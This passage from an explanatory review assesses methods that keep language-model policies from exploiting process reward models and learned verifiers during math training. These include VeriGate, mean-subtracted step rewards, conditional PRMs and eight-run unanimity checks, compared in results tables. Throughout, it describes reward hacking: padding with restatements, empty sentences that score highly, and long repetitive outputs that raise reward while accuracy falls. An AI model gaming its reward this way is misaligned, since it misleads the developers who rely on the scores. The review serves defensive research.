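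The automatic labels for proofs are safer because a confirmed flaw can fail a proof even when many analyses are favorable. They also build on a verifier that had already learned from experts. But a blind spot shared by the verifier and meta-verifier can still pass from one round to the next. Occasional expert checks of proofs labeled correct would show whether this is happening.

These outside labels are hardest to get where a learned verifier is most useful, because a developer who can reliably check every answer can often use that check to reward the policy directly.

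### Using the PRM only when every answer is wrong

When a reliable but incomplete check exists, developers can give it priority over the learned verifier. The hybrid reward of Huang and colleagues did this for each answer separately, so the learned verifier could still reward an answer that was just a bracket, even when another answer to the same question was right.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) applies the rule to whole groups of answers. If a group contains both right and wrong final answers, only the rule-based reward counts. If every answer is wrong, a PRM's step scores determine the update. If every answer is right, the policy gets no reward signal. An exploit that gives a wrong answer therefore earns less reward than a right answer in the same group, however highly the PRM scores it.

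The PRM takes over more often on harder problems. If the policy solves a problem 30% of the time, all eight answers in a group are wrong about 6% of the time. At a success rate of 2%, this rises to 85%. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters got every sampled answer wrong on 45.6% of problems in the MATH dataset and 82.9% in a harder one.

In these groups, each step's reward is the sum of the PRM's scores for that step and all later ones. The algorithm then normalizes these sums over all steps in the group, as GRPO does with rewards. The table shows accuracy after training on MATH, as an average calculated from the individual scores on six benchmarks.

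| Reward | 1.5B policy | 7B policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers only | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| PRM score for the whole solution | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| The same PRM score, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7% | – |
| PRM step scores on every problem | 21.7% | – |
| VeriGate | 27.8% | 43.6% |

When the PRM was used only on all-wrong groups, the smaller policy improved slightly instead of collapsing, even when the PRM gave only one score per solution. The restriction therefore seems to matter more than the step-level formula. Agrawal and colleagues report gains of about 20% and 12%, but these are averages of the relative gains on each benchmark. In percentage points, the gains are 3.0 and 1.6, and about two thirds of the 3.0-point gain comes from a single competition set.

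The method uses the PRM's scores to determine which solutions are reinforced on the hardest problems, where Lyu and colleagues found exploitation. Every solution reinforced on these problems has a final answer that the checker rejected, although some of its steps may be sound. Agrawal and colleagues prove that raising or rescaling all of a group's summed step scores together doesn't affect training. This doesn't protect against an exploit that raises the scores of some solutions more than others.

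Normalizing doesn't stop the sum from favoring padding. Suppose every step scores 0.9, and one solution has two steps while another has four. Each step's sum includes its own score and all later ones, so the first two steps of the longer solution get 3.6 and 2.7, both above the group's average of 1.95. Both steps of the shorter solution fall below that average, so the update favors the longer solution's opening.

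In a test on hard problems, policies trained with VeriGate answered 1.6% correctly, and those trained with whole-solution PRM scores answered 1.7%. VeriGate's solutions scored lower on the PRM used in training (0.20 against 0.51) but higher on a different PRM (0.14 against 0.03). This suggests that the VeriGate policies exploited the training PRM less, though the second PRM is also a fallible measure of reasoning.

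### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A developer can also add step scores to the reward for a correct answer without letting them change which policy is best. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, propose two ways to do this. The simpler one subtracts the average PRM score F̄ of a solution from the score Fₜ of each step:

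F′ₜ = Fₜ − F̄.

The adjusted step scores for each solution always add up to zero, so the PRM can still direct credit towards particular steps but can't make a wrong solution worth more than a right one. For example, suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns none. A solution with a right answer has three steps scored 1, −1 and 1, and one with a wrong answer has six steps scored 1 each. Adding the original step scores to the points for the answer gives the right solution 2 points and the wrong one 6. After the adjustment, the totals are 1 and 0.

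The other method lowers the scores of wrong solutions and raises those of correct ones only enough to keep the correct ones ahead.

Forbes and colleagues tested both methods on a dataset of about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions, with each step labelled good or bad. Under simple addition, 3.2% of the solutions had a wrong answer but the highest total reward for their question, and another 44.8% had a right answer but less than the highest total. An earlier correction called DELTA raised the first figure to 13.5% and lowered the second to 0.6%. Both new methods reduced both figures to zero.

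For the simpler method, the result of zero follows directly from the arithmetic, so the test confirms the incentive but provides little evidence about training. The researchers didn't train a policy. Their proof is about the optimal policy, which imperfect training may never reach.

The guarantee also has a drawback for anyone who wants to reward valid reasoning, because it treats the final answer as the true reward. With the simpler method, a right answer reached through two mistakes that cancel out earns the same total reward as a sound solution, even if the PRM detects both mistakes. Limiting the harm from a bad PRM in this way also limits the benefit of a reliable one.

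### Step rewards that depend on earlier steps

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, change what the PRM estimates. Their model predicts h(t), the probability that the solution first goes wrong at step t, given that all earlier steps were correct. The probability that the whole solution of T steps succeeds is then

S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T)),

and the reward for each step is log(1 − h(t)). These rewards add up to log S(T).

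No step can have a reward above zero, so padding doesn't increase the total reward. Three steps that are each 90% likely to be correct have a total reward of −0.32. Adding three restatements that are each 99% likely to be correct lowers it to −0.35.

Zhang and colleagues derive the formula from the same reward-shaping theory that Forbes and colleagues use. That theory's guarantee applies when the step rewards supplement a true outcome reward. When Zhang and colleagues train without checking final answers, the policy maximizes the model's estimate of success, so it can still benefit from inflating that estimate. The maximum score is zero, and an empty opening sentence like the one the Qwen PRM gave full marks could also score close to that.

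They trained 7-billion-parameter policies with several rewards. The averages below cover six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Without checking final answers | With answer checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No PRM | – | 43.7% |
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% | – |
| PRM trained to rank steps | 36.6% | – |
| Minimum rule of Cheng and colleagues | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| Conditional PRM | 48.5% | 49.7% |

With the ordinary and ranking PRMs, the policies' outputs became long and repetitive, and reward rose quickly while accuracy fell. With the conditional PRM, accuracy kept improving, even without answer checks. This closed-loop test provides one of the strongest results for a learned verifier of reasoning.

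The lead over answer checks alone is less certain than it appears from the averages, because it shrinks from 4.9 to 2.3 points without the two AIME competitions, which have only 30 problems each. The method also requires labels that mark the first wrong step. Without the part of training that uses those labels, accuracy in a best-of-64 test fell from 55.8% to 39.2%. With labels for a tenth of the usual data, it was 49.6%.

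### Requiring every check to agree

Verifiers that write an analysis can reach different verdicts on the same proof from one run to the next. For *AdvancedMathBench*, a benchmark of university-level proofs, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran their verifier eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight verdicts were favorable. They had trained the verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs.

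| Verification | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained verifier | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| All eight checks must agree | 79.4% | 85.0% |

The rule cut the false-positive rate from 23% to 15% and raised J from 0.58 to 0.64, but it needed eight times as many verification runs and still rejected about a fifth of valid proofs. The test used only 94 proofs, so the difference amounts to a handful of them.

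These figures also show that the eight checks usually agreed. If they had been independent, with each accepting 23% of invalid proofs, all eight would have accepted fewer than one in 100,000 invalid proofs and only 19% of valid ones. In fact, all eight accepted 15% of invalid proofs and 79.4% of valid ones, so the verifier mostly repeated its own mistakes. A different verifier might add more than another run of the same one, but strictness alone isn't enough. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 80.0% of the invalid proofs in this test but accepted only 63.2% of the valid ones.

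Kong and colleagues used the unanimity rule to grade proofs and didn't train a policy against it. In training, the rule would work well against errors that the verifier accepts at random. An error with a 60% chance of passing each independent check would pass all eight less than 2% of the time. But an exploit that the verifier accepts every time would still pass, and because the rule also rejects more correct proofs, training could favour the exploit more strongly.
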